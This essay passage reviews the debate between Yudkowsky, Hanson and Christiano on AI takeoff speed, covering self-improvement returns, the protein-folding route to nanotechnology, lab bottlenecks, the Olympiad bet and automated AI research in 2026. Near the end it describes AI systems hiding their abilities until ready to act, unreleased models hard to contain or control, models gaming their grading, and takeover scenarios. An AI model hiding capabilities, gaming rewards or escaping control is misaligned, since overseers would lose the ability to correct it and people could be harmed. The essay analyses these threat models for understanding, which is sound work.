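Yudkowsky's main example was a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, several strong young players coordinated them, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimated that the voters had about 10^18 synapses, the connections between brain cells, against Kasparov's 10^14. Numbers did help, since the team played far better than its best individual members, but having ten thousand times as many synapses was not enough to beat Kasparov.

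Yudkowsky added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online forum during the game, and that this weakened the evidence "substantially." Kasparov could use his opponents' ideas as well as his own. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than he was, and a majority vote is a crude way to combine what people know. The game shows how little adding more amateurs can help, but it is weak evidence about what a million copies of one expert could do.

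Yudkowsky also had the impression that science and technology changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though there were far more scientists. One explanation is that discoveries have to come one after another, in which case copies of an AI would face the same limit. Another is that human institutions waste talent, for example when a new theory is accepted only after its opponents retire. An AI could avoid this second problem, which Yudkowsky thought was the larger one, though he admitted that the sociology of science was not his field.

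Faster thinking helps more than additional thinkers when each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky calculated that a conversation with one statement every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10^12 statements. A processor from 2013 performed about 100 times as many sequential steps in a day. He still expected speed to matter less than quality of thought, noting that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons.

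Yudkowsky was less sure about size, though he believed that progress in AI had always come mostly from software. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has depended on scale much more than this suggests. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2, released the year before. The human brain grew only fourfold in five million years. If better AI requires much larger computers, an AI cannot improve much just by rewriting its code.

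But algorithms have improved too, and Epoch AI estimates that this has cut the computing power needed for a given result several-fold a year. The two kinds of progress also reinforce each other, because a better algorithm is worth more on a larger computer. Yudkowsky gave the example of a $1 million innovation that improves everything a company does by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company.

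Yudkowsky considered that a group might take a promising design and run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power, which could push *k*, the return on self-improvement, above 1. He saw no way to estimate the probability of this, but he did not expect scale to be the main route to growth.

### Protein folding and nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a self-improving AI gains physical power by learning to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the custom proteins to build microscopic factories. The factories lead to molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. He argued that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter."

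AI has since largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes protein folding as a grand challenge that AI has solved. Nanotechnology of the kind Yudkowsky described has not followed in the five years since AlphaFold 2 was published.

AlphaFold 2 does not refute the scenario as a whole, because it is a specialized program that cannot plan a project or order proteins from a laboratory, while Yudkowsky was imagining a general AI on its way to superintelligence. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also a much smaller task than designing a working machine out of new ones. But solving protein folding can no longer be treated as the point at which an AI gains great material power. That part of the scenario now depends on a much vaguer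 possibility that Yudkowsky had allowed for, that an AI might do "something else even more clever" instead.

AlphaFold 2 supports Yudkowsky's view that a machine can get a great deal out of existing data. It predicts protein structures that researchers would otherwise have to work out by experiment, but it learned to do this from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

In 2021 Yudkowsky gave his own explanation for AlphaFold 2's limited real-world impact. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest of the delay was "bureaucratic time," which would remain until an AI could bypass the bureaucracy. But some of that time is spent manufacturing a vaccine and testing whether it works in people, and an AI would still have to wait for both.

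### Mathematics and the laboratory

Yudkowsky raised the problem of slow experiments in 2013, writing that doubling the speed at which astronomers think might only make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time." New instruments take longer to build than new software, so waiting for them could slow a takeoff, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

Yudkowsky thought most fields were different, because most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. If the equipment were the bottleneck, it would run around the clock. This is a good argument for a limited speedup. If a laboratory keeps its equipment busy for eight hours a day, tireless researchers can triple its output before they need more equipment.

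Yudkowsky gave theoretical mathematics as his example of a field limited only by thinking, and AI made great progress in it in 2026. In August an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher who regretted that none of them was a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 results at once on 6 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no efficient algorithm can find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one.

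A reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a more general version of it, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

AI has changed the work of most scientists much less. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or made them about 20% faster in a 40-hour week. Nearly half of them reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported that AI was helping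 less in the laboratory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages were for reading and writing.

The comparison is not entirely fair to laboratory science. OpenAI's August results came from an unreleased model, while the surveyed scientists were mostly fitting AI into their existing work. The scientists also estimated their own productivity, whereas Lean can check a proof line by line. But the growing backlog is what we would expect if thinking became easier and experiments did not.

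Even in mathematics, results do not immediately give people power over the physical world. Three days after the October release, Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the results, and people had understood almost none of the proofs. He expected uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, unless they left that work to AI as well.

AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or for telescope time, although computing power can still be a bottleneck. An AI might therefore improve its own software quickly but still have to wait for laboratories and factories before it could build anything new.

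## Sudden or gradual, one project or many: Christiano's objection and the record since

An AI could gradually become better at AI research over several years, while people watched and reacted, or it could contribute little for a long time and then surpass everyone within weeks. Yudkowsky expected something like the sudden scenario, and Paul Christiano became the best-known defender of the gradual one.

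### Stall or breakthrough

Yudkowsky read evolution as showing that roughly steady pressure from natural selection produced steady gains in intelligence. He then considered an AI that faces an equally hard problem but supplies the pressure itself. A weak AI would stall because it would find nothing comparable to what selection found over millions of years. A stronger one would improve, which would increase the pressure and make it improve faster and faster. A few AIs in between might improve slowly and steadily, but Yudkowsky thought this range "need not be wide", and any AI in it would already be moving toward explosive improvement.

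Good had assumed that the explosion would start with a machine far better than people at everything, but Yudkowsky thought a much less capable one could start it. Natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, but it produced humans after perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Human engineers are much cleverer than natural selection and have tried far fewer designs. An AI might succeed with less intelligence than the engineers and less searching than evolution, because it could use each improvement to help find the next.

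As an upper limit on the ability an explosion would need, he imagined a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI with John von Neumann's ability that explores computer science in more depth and breadth than any earlier designer. If that AI could not build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess was that an explosion needs much more than an improved optimizing compiler but significantly less than a fast parallel von Neumann. He based the guess mostly on ignorance, reasoning that the range is wide and the answer probably isn't near either end. He also allowed that an AI might contribute almost nothing until it could do computer science about as well as people, just as mice would be hopeless at redesigning mice.

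### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a testable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows at a little under 3% a year, which doubles it in about 25 years.

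So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in modern economic history. AI Impacts contrasts his definition with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries and "moderate" if it lasted months or years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model of a gradual but quick takeoff, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

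Christiano mainly argues that people usually learn to build a slightly worse version of something before learning to build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very powerful, and it would make the economy grow almost as fast. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that some AI will be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it.

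He supported this with a general claim about technology. When something is obviously valuable, many people work on it and take the easy gains as soon as they appear. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one and attracts investment while it catches up, so observers can see the crossing coming. (Evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, which is why he gave that example little weight.)

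But whether "many people" are working on something depends on how we draw the boundaries of the field. When the Wright brothers built their airplane, many people were working on flight, if we count balloons and airships, but few were working on powered airplanes. If a small group invented a new kind of AI and pulled far ahead, one could always say afterwards that nobody else had been working on that kind.

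In 2021 Christiano himself put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own definition, and 10 to 20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected. He also withdrew a claim that a fast takeoff would break every plausible historical precedent. In one set of estimates of ancient output, output twice doubled around the rise of farming without first doubling over an interval four times as long. Those estimates rest largely on guesses about ancient populations, so they are weak evidence for either side.

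### Thresholds, regulation and hindsight

Yudkowsky replied at length in 2021. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would have almost the same effect. He noted that the Wright brothers' prototypes before the *Flyer* were not airplanes that flew 80% slower, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing still has good reason to behave itself, but loses that reason once it can hide everything.

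Yudkowsky was especially dismissive of the argument about mediocre self-improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his answer that there is a "very huge gap" in behavior between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He thought an AI that was mediocre at self-improvement might come a month before a great one, or perhaps an hour.

This comparison leaves out the human researchers. If people contribute one unit of improvement in each round of research, and every unit leads to *k* more in the next round, then the total per round settles at 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. That is 2 units when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. AI would therefore multiply human research many times over before it could carry on alone. Fermi's pile behaved similarly. As Yudkowsky describes, each time the team pulled the control rod out a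 little further, the neutron level rose and then leveled off at a higher value, until the last pull, when it kept rising.

There is plenty of warning if a loop's *k* rises slowly toward the threshold, but almost none if a single invention takes it from 0.5 to 1.5. The amount of warning depends on how fast *k* rises, which we can't infer from the difference between 0.999 and 1.001.

Scott Alexander made a similar point in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that as AI improves, each breakthrough should need fewer hours of human work. That number will already be tiny before it reaches zero, so the last step should make little difference. A sudden jump would require a long gap in which better AI brings no extra help with research, and Alexander saw no particular evidence of one.

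Yudkowsky had a better argument about world output. Governments can keep a useful technology off the market for years, so he thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. An AI with hostile plans could also hide its abilities until it was ready to act. In his main scenario, growth stays at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. AI progress in the laboratories could then be smooth and still not show up in economic statistics.

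Yudkowsky also argued that smooth curves are easy to find in hindsight. For example, language models had improved steadily on a standard test of how well they predict text, but nobody could have said in advance which abilities would come with which score. Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual change in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does or any other measure Yudkowsky named. This was a fair challenge, because a forecast of steady growth followed by sudden death is hard to test when it looks the same as a forecast of steady growth until the last moment.

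Even so, readers moved somewhat toward Yudkowsky. Alexander reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance, about 4% lower than before the debate. In a small survey that used a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7. Alexander himself still thought Christiano was more likely to be right.

### The Olympiad bet

The two men did find one disagreement they could test soon, about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a two-day, six-problem contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano published in February 2022, sets out the terms. He gave at most an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving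 the hardest problem.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Otherwise Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of no gold was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later spelled out the rules in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems.

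Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's system got the same score. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Christiano confirmed the result.

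Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had warned that the bet's outcome would be weak evidence about the deeper dispute. Few people had been working on automated proof, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and his claim about crowded fields did not really apply. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question for long.

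How the medal was won fits Christiano's account rather well. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that models already on sale had done decently on the same problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the harder problems when it had four attempts, and came fairly close on two easier ones. AI had improved faster than Christiano expected, but a model only slightly worse than the winners was already on sale.

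### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest (a local takeoff) or many would advance together by trading improvements (a global one). Yudkowsky approached this by asking why the most advanced country doesn't move further and further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned. But early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because chimpanzees had no way to copy human genes.

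An AI project's lead is hard to copy if there are few projects, each keeps its methods secret, and their systems are too different for one to use another's improvements. The lead disappears quickly if the systems are alike and a firm earns more by selling an improvement than by keeping it. Yudkowsky compares such a firm to Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it for himself.

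The speed of takeoff also affects how far one project can pull ahead of the others. If an AI's abilities double once a year, a project with a seven-day lead is only about 1.3% ahead. If they double every day, the same lead makes it 128 times as capable. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff mainly because he expected very high returns, so anyone who doubts the speed has less reason to expect a single winner. He did concede to Hanson that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared ideas, and that this had made him take a global takeoff more seriously.

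Humans would not necessarily benefit from a global takeoff either. AIs could exchange better algorithms, but nobody could install them in a human brain. Yudkowsky compared humans in this situation to a poor country that keeps out foreign investment by law and can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbors grow rich.

### Automated AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

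Christiano's side can cite this as an example of mediocre self-improvement. AI led 26% of the work at a leading company for a time without setting off an explosion, whereas Yudkowsky had suggested that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour. The effect on speed may also be modest. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that the share grew at least 26-fold in six months. At that rate it would have reached 100% before the end of the year. Such growth usually slows before then because the hardest tasks tend to come last, but six months is a short time for governments to respond. World output has not jumped either. Yudkowsky predicted this, but Christiano never expected a jump this early.

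The public evidence favors Hanson on whether there would be one leading project or many. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on its index of many benchmarks. The companies also build broadly similar systems, so an idea that works for one will probably work for the other.

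But public models are not the strongest ones. Axios reported the same month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have far more powerful models they have not released, and that these were hard to contain or control in internal tests. That is close to the secrecy Yudkowsky described, and outsiders cannot tell whether either company is ahead. Even a real tie would not rule out a local takeoff, because in his scenario the winner may be only days ahead when the fast part begins. Still, several years of rapid progress have not produced a single dominant project.

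### What Yudkowsky and Christiano think now

Neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw how AI would develop. Alexander thinks Hanson's position has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. Yudkowsky admitted in 2021 that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He concluded that reality could be even more extreme than his own view.

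Progress was faster than he expected, but it came in a different order. AI became useful for a wide range of work years before it could redesign itself. In that respect, the last few years look more like Christiano's account than like a program suddenly acquiring the right insight.

Yudkowsky's case for the danger of AI no longer depends on a hard takeoff. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in 2025, he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their argument depends on AI becoming strong enough to defeat humanity and on the methods for controlling it failing once it has. Both could happen after years of gradual progress. A slow takeoff would let people learn more from weaker systems first, which would make the argument less certain but wouldn't refute it.

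Christiano has become more alarmed. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." That timeline is hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff as he defined it. For world output to complete a four-year doubling by November 2029, it would have had to start doubling in November 2025. If output grew by 3% in the first year, it would have to grow by about 25% a year over the next three.

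A takeover could come before any doubling of world output, slow or fast. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against relying on world output because people might lose control of events before AI has much effect on the economy. Yudkowsky had argued much the same in 2021. But Christiano's warning does not depend on a sudden leap in intelligence. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.
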